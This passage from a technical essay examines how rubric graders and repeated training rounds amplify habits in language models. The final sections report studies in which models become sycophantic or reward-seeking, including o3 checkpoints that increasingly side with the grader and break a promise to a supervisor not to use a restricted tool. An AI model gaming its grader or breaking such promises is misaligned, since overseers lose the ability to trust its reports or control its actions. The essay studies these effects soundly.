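Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated rules with human criteria. Five methods for generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of their rules matched no human criterion. An unmatched rule may still be sensible, but it takes up part of the total weight. Generating more rules did not help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, when it used 32 sampled rubrics instead of four. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two human criteria per prompt and 85.3% with eight.

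Other comparisons find that models miss important criteria. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics from untrained models matched human ones poorly in wording and only moderately in meaning. In a blind check of 80 rubrics in *C2* (2026), 21.3% of those written by a small Qwen model left out a key requirement. After the model was trained to write rubrics, the figure fell to 10%.

Models can write much better rules when they learn from human preferences. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that models tend to describe a good answer in general terms, such as clear and complete, but a useful rule has to separate two answers that are close in quality. They showed GPT-OSS-120B pairs of answers from a set of about 36,600, each marked with the answer people preferred, and asked it for rules to tell them apart. An algorithm then learned how much each rule should count and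 which rules suited each prompt. They repeated this process on pairs that the method still got wrong.

The same grader reached 59.0% accuracy on *RubricBench* with self-written rubrics, 82.8% with the learned rules and 83.1% with human rubrics. On safety prompts, accuracy was 83.8% with the learned rules and 92.5% with human rubrics. Sun and colleagues suggest that human rubrics better capture rare, high-stakes distinctions, such as when to refuse.

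The information about priorities in the learned rules came from people, so the result does not show that a model can work out those priorities alone. The training pairs also came from one of the datasets used to build *RubricBench*. The researchers removed overlapping text, but the method may still have learned preferences specific to that dataset's annotators.

Even with good rules, the result depends on how the grader applies them. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, the human rubric required complete replacement code. The grader noted that one answer lacked it but chose that answer anyway because its explanation was better. In another case, both answers failed an essential requirement, and the grader chose the one that met more of the other requirements.

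### Human editors

The *RubricBench* annotators wrote their criteria from the prompt alone, so the answers could not influence the standard. Two people worked independently, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria on which they agreed.

A developer who patches a rubric cannot work this way, because a patch responds to an answer the developer has read. People's criteria also change as they read outputs, an effect known as criteria drift, which Shankar and colleagues discussed in 2024. Such a change is not necessarily a mistake, because reading answers can reveal a requirement the developer had forgotten. But a developer who has read hundreds of long answers may come to regard a moderately long one as concise, so the standard shifts along with the model's outputs.

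Checking a revised rubric against a benchmark gives limited protection. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that rubric edits can pass benchmark checks and still shift verdicts on other kinds of prompts, and that policies trained on those verdicts inherit the shift.

### When one model family does every job

These biases could reinforce one another when the same family of models writes the rules, grades the answers and supplies the next policy. In the savings example, the rule writer omits any rule about asking for the interest rate. The policy assumes a rate of 3%, the grader accepts the calculation, and training makes such guesses more common. A model from the same family then searches the high-scoring answers for failures, but it may find nothing wrong and write no patch. If the new policy becomes the next grader, it keeps the habit of guessing. A human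 reviewer or an unrelated model might notice the problem, but the cycle doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

Earlier verdicts can also influence later ones. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In some cases, a note described the text as a revision and gave a made-up earlier score below the acceptance mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when the note was included. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell the most, by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it accepted fell by 22 percentage points. A warning to ignore the note did not reduce the effect on the model and task where the researchers tested it.

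In a separate test on a company's classification data, showing the grader an earlier wrong label prevented 48% of the corrections it would otherwise have made. Most rubric graders see each answer without its history, so this bias would not normally affect them, but it is a risk for systems that keep past judgements in the prompt. AMARIS's memory may create a similar risk, but nobody has tested this.

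The evidence for each bias comes from separate experiments, mostly on finished answers, and none of them shows that self-preference grows from one round to the next. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking and make training deteriorate sooner, but they leave testing this to future work. The closest evidence from training is mildly reassuring. Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the policy, rule writer and grader, and the run kept most of the benchmark gains. However, the rule writer and grader did not change as the policy learned.

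## What carries over from one training round to the next

A grader's bias does more harm if its effects build up over several rounds, and whether they do depends on what carries over from one round to the next. Developers who continue from the latest policy keep its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Those who restart from the base model (here, the model before the first round) discard those weights but usually keep the patched rubric, and often the grader and some of the training data.

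### When a constant bias adds up

Training with a KL penalty has a known ideal result. If a round maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, the best possible policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β)

Here π(y) is the probability of answer y, and r(y) is its reward. The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. It uses ∝ ("proportional to") because the results must still be rescaled to sum to 1.

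If the penalty in round t refers to the previous round's model, the formula becomes π_t ∝ π_(t−1) exp(r_t / β). *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026) uses the same update for control tasks. Substituting each round into the next gives the result after T rounds:

π_T ∝ π_0 exp((r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T) / β)

The rewards add up in the exponent. A reward from round 2 still shapes the model in round 6, even if the developers deleted the rule behind it in round 3. If every round restarts from the base model and the penalty refers to that model, the earlier rewards drop out:

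π_T ∝ π_0 exp(r_T / β)

Suppose 5% of the base model's answers open with a disclaimer, and the grader gives those answers an undeserved bonus in every round, perhaps through self-preference. The bonus adds 0.3 to r/β, which is 0.03 on a reward scale from 0 to 1 if β is 0.1. Nothing else in the reward favours or opposes disclaimers.

A rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and the bonus multiplies the odds by e^0.3, or 1.35. If training restarts each round, the odds are 1.35 to 19 after any number of rounds, a rate of about 7%. If each round continues from the last, six rounds multiply the odds by e^1.8, or 6.05, and raise the rate to about 24%. The rate rises by 1.6 percentage points in the first round and by 5.1 in the sixth, so no single round's increase looks alarming.

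A penalty can also refer to both models at once. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) gives the formula for an algorithm that does this at every update. Applied to whole rounds, with a share a of the penalty on the base model, it becomes

π_t ∝ π_0^a × π_(t−1)^(1−a) × exp(r_t / β)

When a share a of the penalty is on the base model, each round keeps only a fraction 1 − a of the shift it inherits. The effects of old rewards therefore fade, and a constant bias levels off at 1/a times its one-round effect. With a = 0.25, the bonus's accumulated effect never exceeds 0.3 / 0.25 = 1.2, which corresponds to a rate of 14.9%.

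The table gives the share of answers with a disclaimer. In the last column, the developers fix the grader after round 3.

| What the penalty refers to | After 1 round | After 3 | After 6 | After 6, grader fixed after 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous round's model | 6.6% | 11.5% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| Previous model (3/4) and base model (1/4) | 6.6% | 9.5% | 12.4% | 6.6% |
| Base model | 6.6% | 6.6% | 6.6% | 5.0% |

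Fixing the grader stops the growth in a continued model but does not undo it.

### How far the assumptions hold

The calculation assumes that training reaches its optimum in each round, where the result depends only on the reference model and the reward, not on the starting weights. Real runs stop earlier, so a policy trained from the latest weights can retain behavior from earlier rounds even if the penalty refers to the base model. Without an effective penalty, as in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, the formula doesn't apply, and the amount of training limits how far the policy moves. The rewards can also add up within a single run if the developers keep replacing the reference model, as DeepSeek did for *DeepSeek-R1*.

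A second assumption is that the bias stays constant. One reason it might not, according to Shan and Shao, is that a policy that learns to satisfy a criterion's literal wording changes what that criterion rewards in practice. The bias can grow during training, as it seemed to with the weak grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, and it can shrink if developers improve the grader.

The calculation also assumes that no patch opposes the habit. Suppose the developers notice the disclaimers after six continued rounds and add a rule worth −0.3 in r/β. This cancels the bonus for the new round, so the rate stays at 24%. To return to 5% in one round, the rule would have to be worth −2.1, because it must cancel the new bonus and reverse the previous six. With restarts, −0.3 would be enough. A continued model therefore needs a much stronger patch for the same fault, and a stronger patch is more likely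 to disturb other priorities.

Restarting the policy each round also has a limit, because the rubric carries over even when the model's weights do not. Suppose the developers start with ten rules of equal weight and add one each round, and every new rule favours disclaimers by the same amount. The first added rule raises r/β for disclaimers by 0.3. Six added rules together raise it by about 1.24, because the reward is divided by the total weight of the rules. A policy that restarts each round would reach a disclaimer rate of 15% in the sixth round, because the latest rubric contains all six added rules. A policy that continues from round to round would train on one added rule in the first round, two in the second and so on, and would reach about 88%.

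Wu and colleagues provide some protection against this build-up in AMARIS by using the update prompt to tell the rule writer to keep the rubric small and not to create several rules that reward or penalise the same thing. This prevents obvious duplicates, but two rules on different subjects can still favour the same habit.

### Repeated training on selected answers

Rewards can also add up through the training data. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study a loop in which a model generates K outputs, a person picks one, and the next model learns to reproduce the picks. The chance of picking an output is proportional to e^r, where r is how much the person values it. As K grows, each round approaches

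p_(t+1)(x) ∝ p_t(x) exp(r(x))

This is the accumulation formula with β equal to 1, although nobody has calculated a reward or applied a penalty. After t rounds, the model matches the ideal result of a single run of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with β = 1/t. Training for more rounds is therefore like steadily reducing the KL penalty, which strengthens both intended and unintended preferences.

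Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, and that the model eventually produces only outputs with the highest reward. A small K slows the change, because no output can become more than K times as likely in one round.

The theory assumes that each new model reproduces its training data perfectly. In that case, restarting from the base model would not help, because the selected outputs would teach it the accumulated preference anyway. Mixing in data from a fixed source does help. Let λ be the amount of selected data for each unit of reference data. If λ is below 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence from the reference stays below a fixed limit for any number of rounds:

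D_KL(p_t || p_ref) ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1))

With four outputs to choose from, this guarantee holds only if selected data makes up less than a quarter of the mix. At λ = 0.2, where selected data is one-sixth of the mix, the limit is 0.92. The same reasoning implies that no kind of output can become more than 2.5 times as common as in the reference, so a habit found in 5% of reference outputs could reach at most 12.5%.

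Ferbach and colleagues ran experiments on simple synthetic data and small images. In one, a model generated 50,000 images per round, and they kept 2,500 of them using a classifier's confidence as the reward. The reward was not defined by image type, but the classifier was more confident about some types than others. Over repeated rounds, the proportions of the ten types grew more uneven. When selected images made up only a third of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before levelling off. A rubric grader that is more confident about some kinds of answer could have a similar effect, although this experiment involved neither language nor rubrics.

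People's preferences may also change as they see more of a model's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) adds this effect to the theory and finds that it changes where the loop settles. The paper tests the result on images and on news text from GPT-2, and lists preference drift and loss of diversity as the main risks. This matters for patching because the reviewers who write the next rule have been reading the current model's answers, as with criteria drift.

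### Can a bias grow without a reward?

In the models so far, a bias grows because some reward or selection favours it. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue that a bias can grow without either. They use iterated learning, a theory that cognitive scientists developed to explain how languages change as each generation learns from the last. Every learner starts with the same prior beliefs, updates them on examples from its predecessor, settles on the most probable explanation, and produces examples for the next learner. Ren and colleagues prove that after enough generations, the learners converge on an explanation that their shared prior favours. If a filter on the examples rules out some explanations, the learners converge on a favoured one among those that remain.

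In this theory, each learner starts afresh, so only the examples carry over. The result depends on each learner choosing the most probable explanation, which turns a slight preference into a firm choice. A learner that instead sampled explanations in proportion to their probability would, on average, reproduce the prior without strengthening it. A language model that samples answers normally is somewhere between these cases. In the experiments, models converged faster at lower sampling temperatures, which make the most likely answers even more likely.

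In one of those experiments, models had to work out which of five objects turned on a light and then write examples for the next generation. The researchers renamed one object "screen" and added an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. They tried six prompts that varied the strength of this false hint. When the examples gave little evidence about the answer, five of the six prompts led the models to conclude that the screen did not turn on the light.

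These models learned from examples in their prompts, and their weights did not change. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) extends the approach to fine-tuning and argues that passing more text between generations slows the amplification but doesn't stop it.

Ren and colleagues also ran a test closer to rubric training, in which they trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO adjusts a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, a second model ranked them by helpfulness, and the best and worst became the next training pair. The answers grew much longer than those of a model trained with ordinary RLHF. When the researchers instructed the ranking model to prefer concise answers, length grew more slowly and helpfulness stayed high. A stricter demand for brevity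 reduced helpfulness.

The ranking model may have ranked longer answers higher from the start, so the growth in length could have come from a constant grader bias rather than the policy's own prior. Either way, the instruction to prefer concise answers was too weak to cancel the bias toward length.

### When traits persist, fade or grow

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* ("idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect), Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits grow stronger over repeated training. They gave each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and a superstitious belief in luck, and then trained each generation on the previous one's outputs. GPT-4o-mini scored, on a scale from 1 to 100, how strongly the answers to 12 questions showed the trait. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle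 or later, its score rose at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

In the supervised tests, each cycle restarted from the initial model and trained it to imitate the outputs of the previous cycle's model. The traits mostly persisted or faded. The tests used either chat answers or free-form documents, and traits grew stronger in only 12 of the 270 document trials (4.4%).

The rare cases of growth also did not reproduce reliably. One model became more superstitious with 24 initial examples, but with 26 the trait had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. When Roe and colleagues repeated some of the chat tests ten times with new random seeds, the growth reappeared in five of the ten repeats for sycophancy and none for superstition. When they also retrained the first model, the growth never reappeared. With more data per cycle, traits lasted longer, in some cases for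 at least 20 cycles, but did not grow.

This fits the accumulation formula. The supervised tests used all the outputs without favouring any of them, so no reward could add up. Ideally, the trait would stay constant, but it sometimes faded because the copying was imperfect.

In each cycle of the DPO tests, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, so training always pushed towards the trait. When each cycle continued from the previous model's weights, the trait grew across a wide range of settings and became extreme in some runs. The KL penalty was relative to the model at the start of each cycle, as in the accumulation formula. When every cycle restarted from the initial model, the trait grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and it stopped growing after the second cycle.

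That exception makes sense because the DPO data still carried information from one cycle to the next. In ideal DPO training, a restarted model's log-odds shift from the initial model would be 1/β times its predecessor's. With β at 0.1, a value the researchers used, the shift would grow tenfold each cycle despite the restarts. Most restarted runs must therefore have stopped far short of the optimum, and the exception may have come closer to it. Restarting worked well in these tests but may work less well when training is longer and the latest model has shaped the data.

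Strong amplification also tended to damage the answers. In the supervised tests, one highly superstitious model wrote almost nothing but lucky emojis, which a developer would notice immediately. The damage from continued DPO was harder to detect, because GPT-4o-mini still rated the answers as fairly coherent even as their sentences became much shorter.

The DPO design is more extreme than an ordinary rubric because it automatically prefers every answer from the latest model. It resembles training in which users or graders consistently favour a trait, and Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a likely example. They also used small datasets and single-turn prompts, so the results may not apply to the training of frontier models.

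Wang (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, found a less reassuring result for unselected text. GPT-2 leaned further to the political right as it was repeatedly retrained on its own writing. The bias kept growing even under three methods meant to prevent model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that often follows such retraining. Different groups of neurons seemed to be responsible for the bias and the collapse. GPT-2 is much older and smaller than most of the models Roe and colleagues tested, which may explain some of the disagreement. But the result shows that developers can't always rely on poor text quality to reveal a growing bias.

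### When accurate labels correct the reward

The accumulation example gives the policy the same bias in every round. In iterated RLHF, developers collect new human judgements of the latest policy's answers and use them to retrain the reward model, which predicts those judgements. Retraining gives developers a chance to correct the reward where the policy has learned to exploit it.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of this process. The policy had 410 million parameters, the main reward models had 70 million, and a separate model with 7 billion stood in for the human judges. Each round collected the larger model's judgements on answers to 1,000 instructions and trained a new reward model. Over-optimisation appeared as a gap between the rewards from the trained reward model and those from the 7-billion-parameter model.

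The gap shrank and the policy improved over the rounds, although most methods gained little after the third. In the first round, the large model's score turned negative once the policy moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at similar distances. Some over-optimisation remained under every method. The best approach trained each reward model on the judgements from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from the original supervised model.

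Wolf and colleagues also compared restarting the policy with continuing from the latest one, sampling the judgement data the same way in both cases. Restarted policies improved in each round. Continued policies over-optimised again in the second round, and their average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. The researchers attribute this partly to the policy's answers becoming too uniform for further training to change them. Policies that started from a blend of old and new weights improved steadily but did not fully match the restarted ones, and the worst runs did not recover.

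Correcting the reward therefore does not necessarily correct a policy that has already learned from the faulty version. The last column of the earlier table shows a similar result for a continued policy, but for a different reason, which is that the corrected grader neither rewards nor penalises the habit. Wolf and colleagues' new reward models could penalise bad answers, and the policy still failed to improve.

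These results depend on accurate judgements. The large model defined quality in the simulation, so its judgements were always correct. A rubric cycle would benefit similarly only if someone checked the latest policy's answers against a reliable standard. If a biased grader also supplies the checks, the next round can inherit the bias. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that repeatedly retraining the reward model first amplified a bias and later largely suppressed it, but answer quality fell.

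### Experiments with changing rubrics

A full rubric cycle consists of scoring answers with a rubric, searching for failures, patching the rubric and starting a new training run. No published experiment appears to repeat this cycle over several rounds while measuring the model's priorities, but several studies test parts of it.

*RubricOpt* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to accumulating rules across rounds of rubric-reward training. The policy reviews its own failures and proposes changes to a rubric, and a program rejects edits that lack evidence or remove protected wording. The next round trains on the revised rubric. However, the rubric appears in the prompt during DPO and doesn't score answers. The preferred and rejected answers stay the same, and the researchers remove the rubric for evaluation.

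After the first round, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model flagged its rule against unsupported claims as unclear about what counted as common knowledge. The revision added seven words. Chen and colleagues then trained two copies of the model for another round, one with the old rubric and one with the revised rubric, keeping everything else the same. Of the benchmarks, BBH tests reasoning, and the others use a model to judge open-ended answers.

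| Model | BBH | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 14.96 | 6.93 | 53.0 | 3.727 |
| Round 2, old rubric | 18.05 | 6.42 | 54.6 | 3.781 |
| Round 2, revised rubric | 17.80 | 6.83 | 54.5 | 3.836 |

The extra round with the old rubric changed some scores more than the revision did. It raised BBH by 3.09 points and lowered MT-Bench by 0.51. Relative to the old rubric, the revision lowered BBH by 0.25 and raised MT-Bench by 0.41. A developer who compared only the first and last rows would have credited the seven new words with a BBH gain that further training alone would have produced.

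The experiment covers one revision and one random seed, and some of the failures that prompted the revision came from benchmark questions also used to evaluate it. Benchmark scores also do not measure whether the model's priorities changed. Chen and colleagues note that a policy can reinforce its biases when it interprets its own failures, but they did not test for this.

Other systems revise the rubric many times within a single run. Training a new model on the final rubric alone is one way to test whether earlier versions have a lasting effect. In two such tests in *MetaRubric* (2026), the new models recovered only 5.0% and 20.7% of the gains from the full sequence of revisions. The accumulation formula would predict this gap, since a policy trained through all the revisions still reflects rules that were later removed. The paper instead explains it by saying that each version of the rubric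 matched the mistakes the policy was making at the time.

With AMARIS, by contrast, training on the final rubric from the start worked almost as well as revising it throughout, so how much the order of revisions matters may vary widely between systems. Both tests measured quality, and models with different priorities could reach the same score.

In a run described in *HarnessRL* (2026), the system dropped two chemistry criteria and later restored them. Between steps 130 and 260, the average rubric reward fell from 100.0 to 32.8, while a separate measure of quality rose from 58.1 to 61.0. The researchers attribute the fall to the revised rubric, so the lower reward did not mean the answers got worse. The system judges a proposed revision by applying the old and new rubrics to the same recorded answers.

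*RARE* (2026) tests individual rubric revisions by training two copies of a policy for 20 steps from the same checkpoint, one on each version of the rubric. This isolates the immediate effect of a revision, but 20 steps are too few to show whether effects build up. A direct test would apply the same series of revisions to two policies, one that keeps training from one round to the next and one that restarts each round, and compare both with the base model.

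## How rewarded habits spread beyond their rule

A habit that lasts from one training round to the next can also appear on prompts where nobody rewarded it. Developers can limit a rule to one kind of prompt, but they cannot limit its effect in the same way, because the model answers every prompt with the same weights. An update that makes jokes more likely when a user asks for a playful tone also changes weights that the model uses to explain tax forms. Developers cannot tell from the rubric how far such a change will spread.

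### The goblin case

In November 2025, after GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in its answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and those of "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in harmless metaphors, and the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

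The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. Nerdy's instructions were to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. The instructions to be playful explain part of that gap.

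OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. The outputs also differed in other ways, so some of the goblin answers may have scored well because they were more playful throughout, but training would have made the words more common in either case.

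The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. To see whether the habit was spreading beyond them, OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The absolute increases can still be very different. If rates of 4% and 0.05% both double, the first rises by 4 percentage points and the second by 0.05. But the other personalities and the default produced 97.5% of responses, so even a small rise there reached many more people.

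The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning. When developers use a model's answers as training examples, the next model can learn the habit before its own reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

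OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. When employees noticed this while testing the model in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's standing prompt to suppress mentions of creatures.

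That last fix was a patch that left the model's weights unchanged. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblins back. An instruction in one product's prompt also doesn't affect the same model elsewhere.

The goblin case comes closer than the sycophancy update to showing a habit that builds up from one model to the next. But OpenAI has not published a comparison that removes only the creature words from the fine-tuning data, so nobody can tell how much of the rise in GPT-5.5 came from reused outputs and how much from the reward. OpenAI also does not say whether the Nerdy reward used a rubric. Mentioning goblins often is closer to a matter of style than of values, but it is useful as evidence because anyone can count the word. A gradual loss of caution could spread in the same ways, but counting a single word would not reveal it.

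### How a habit grows without a rule

No rule has to mention a habit for training to reward it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that the biologist George Price published in 1970 to track how natural selection changes the average of a trait. In their version, the population consists of a model's possible answers, and one training update takes the place of a generation:

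ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

T is the average level of the habit across all prompts and answers. The score s measures how strongly one answer shows the habit, for example 1 if it mentions a goblin and 0 if not. The weight ω is the factor by which the update multiplies that answer's probability. The covariance is positive if answers with the habit tend to become more likely.

In the idealised model of conflicting rules, the covariance between meeting a rule and the reward played a similar role. Price's equation applies to any habit, whether or not there is a rule for it, and uses the actual change in each answer's probability instead of the reward.

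Suppose training rewards only playfulness, and half of a model's answers are playful. Goblins appear in 16% of the playful answers and 4% of the plain ones, so the overall rate is 10%. One large update then makes every playful answer 1.2 times as likely and every plain answer 0.8 times as likely.

| Kind of answer | Share before | Mention a goblin | ω | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playful | 50% | 16% | 1.2 | 60% |
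| Plain | 50% | 4% | 0.8 | 40% |

The new goblin rate is 0.6 × 16% + 0.4 × 4% = 11.2%, up from 10%. The covariance gives the same rise of 1.2 percentage points, because the average of ω × s is 0.112 and the average of ω (always 1) times the average of s is 0.10. The reward did not depend on goblins. If goblins had been equally common in both kinds of answer, the covariance would have been zero and the rate would have stayed at 10%.

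This kind of growth is limited to 16%, the share of answers that would mention a goblin if every answer became playful. The share could rise further only if playful answers that mention goblins also earned higher rewards than other playful answers, or if fine-tuning directly trained the model to use the word.

The second term, E[ω Δs], measures changes in the score given to the same answer. It is zero for a fixed word count, but not if the developers change the measure between two checks. Suppose they start counting trolls and raccoons too, which adds another 2% of the new answers to the count. The measured rate is then 13.2%, a rise of 3.2 points. The model's change accounts for 1.2 of those points and the new definition for the other 2. Replacing the judge that scores a habit can have the same effect.

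Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They kept the reward fixed and varied how common an irrelevant trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with answer quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no answer had the trait initially, training could not produce it.

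They then trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggestion from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The share of correct suggestions varied from 10% to 90% across runs. To measure sycophancy, they used 512 other questions with wrong suggestions and compared how often the model chose a wrong option when that option was the suggestion and when the suggestion was a different wrong option.

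Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. With four options, following a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing, so a model that struggles with arithmetic gets more reward by deferring, even though the reward doesn't target deference.

The equation's estimates closely matched the measured rise in sycophancy. This shows that a modest sample of answers is enough to estimate the rise, but it doesn't test the equation itself, which is true by definition. The experiment doesn't explain why an update for one kind of prompt changes the probabilities on another, so developers have to measure that change.

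### Why a rare habit can rise suddenly

Another borrowing from population genetics predicts how fast a habit grows. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) starts from the rate of a behaviour after supervised fine-tuning and uses its advantage under the reward to forecast what reinforcement learning will do to it. With the report's learning constant written as k, the equation is

dL/dt ≈ 2 k g p (1 − p)

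Here p is the share of answers that show the behaviour, L is its log-odds, and g is its advantage, measured in standard deviations of the reward within a group of answers. The constant k depends on the training recipe. The developers fitted it to one run and reused it for others. A behaviour spreads if g is positive, declines if g is negative, and stays at the rate set by fine-tuning if g is near zero.

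The factor p appears because the algorithm can reward a habit only when the habit occurs in the sampled answers. Measured in percentage points, growth is proportional to the square of p(1 − p), so with the same advantage, a habit found in 10% of answers grows about 83 times as fast as one found in 1%. The idealised formula for accumulation between rounds omits this factor because it assumes that each round reaches its optimum.

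This may help explain why a tic can go unnoticed for several releases. It also makes reused outputs more of a concern, because if fine-tuning on a model's own answers raises a habit from 1% to 10% before reinforcement learning starts, the habit skips the slowest part of its growth. OpenAI has not published the rates that would show whether the goblin habit followed this curve.

### Which pressures favour a habit

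Price's equation calculates how a given change in probabilities affects a habit. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) looks for the cause of that change. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues published the paper in December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to let developers act on the pressure behind a bad trait instead of penalising the trait wherever they see it. The researchers tested it on several models and reinforcement learning pipelines.

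It predicts that, for the same total amount of computing, more varied training should favour strategies, such as seeking reward, that work across environments (the separate tasks and settings in which a model trains).

Training in more environments can favor a general strategy over local tricks, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 batches, and the push behind a habit is its advantage times the number of batches in which it increases reward. In one environment, a local trick such as repeating the question's keywords has an advantage of 1, and working out what the grader rewards has an advantage of 0.5. If all 1,000 batches come from that environment, the trick gets a push of 1,000 and the general strategy gets 500. If the developer instead spreads the batches evenly over ten environments, each with a different trick, each trick gets only 100. The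 general strategy still gets 500, provided that what the model learns about graders in one environment carries over to the rest.

Training on thousands of different rubrics makes it harder for a model to learn a trick that suits only one. But habits that earn credit under nearly every rubric, such as writing at length or confidently claiming to have met the criteria, are still rewarded just as much. Doing the task well is also rewarded across rubrics, and which of the two training reinforces more depends on how often graders can tell them apart.

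### Siding with the grader

A model that has learned to seek reward is hard to recognise, because it behaves just like a well-meaning one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

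The researchers wrote synthetic documents, in the style of articles and textbooks, as if certain invented facts were true. One set of documents implied that the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in Python and that users or OpenAI's leadership prefer another. A second set reversed the two preferences. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set, gave both copies the same tasks, and compared what they did. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, defines the result as

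grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite

where f is the feature in question and the other party always wants the reverse of what the grader wants. If one copy uses the first kind of loop 80% of the time and the other copy 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other party would have a negative gap.

The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models often interpret such a statement as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated the difference between the grader's and the user's preferences as a trap and wrote the code the user preferred.

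Across 14 coding evaluations, o3 sided with the grader more often as training went on, although the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Its preferences between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. The researchers also tested honesty with a task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it needs the tool to finish. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

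| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

After fine-tuning on either set of documents, the early checkpoint broke fewer promises than before, probably because both sets mentioned honesty so often. Comparing the two copies largely removes that effect.

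To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to exploit their tests. The average gap on one coding feature was 86 points for a version of gpt-oss-120b trained this way, compared with 33 for the original. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which fits Redwood's view that this model had learned the habit less deeply.

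These findings matter for the patching cycle because a patch might teach a reward-seeking model only that this grader penalises the behaviour. The model would then stop wherever it predicted that grader would score it and carry on elsewhere, so a test that resembled training would wrongly suggest that the patch had worked. Højmark and colleagues raise this possibility for alignment training in general. Their o3 results don't establish it for rubrics, since the training run had a different purpose. The results also come from checkpoints without safety training, not the model OpenAI released. The rise during training is consistent with the prediction about variety, but the researchers did not compare different degrees of variety.

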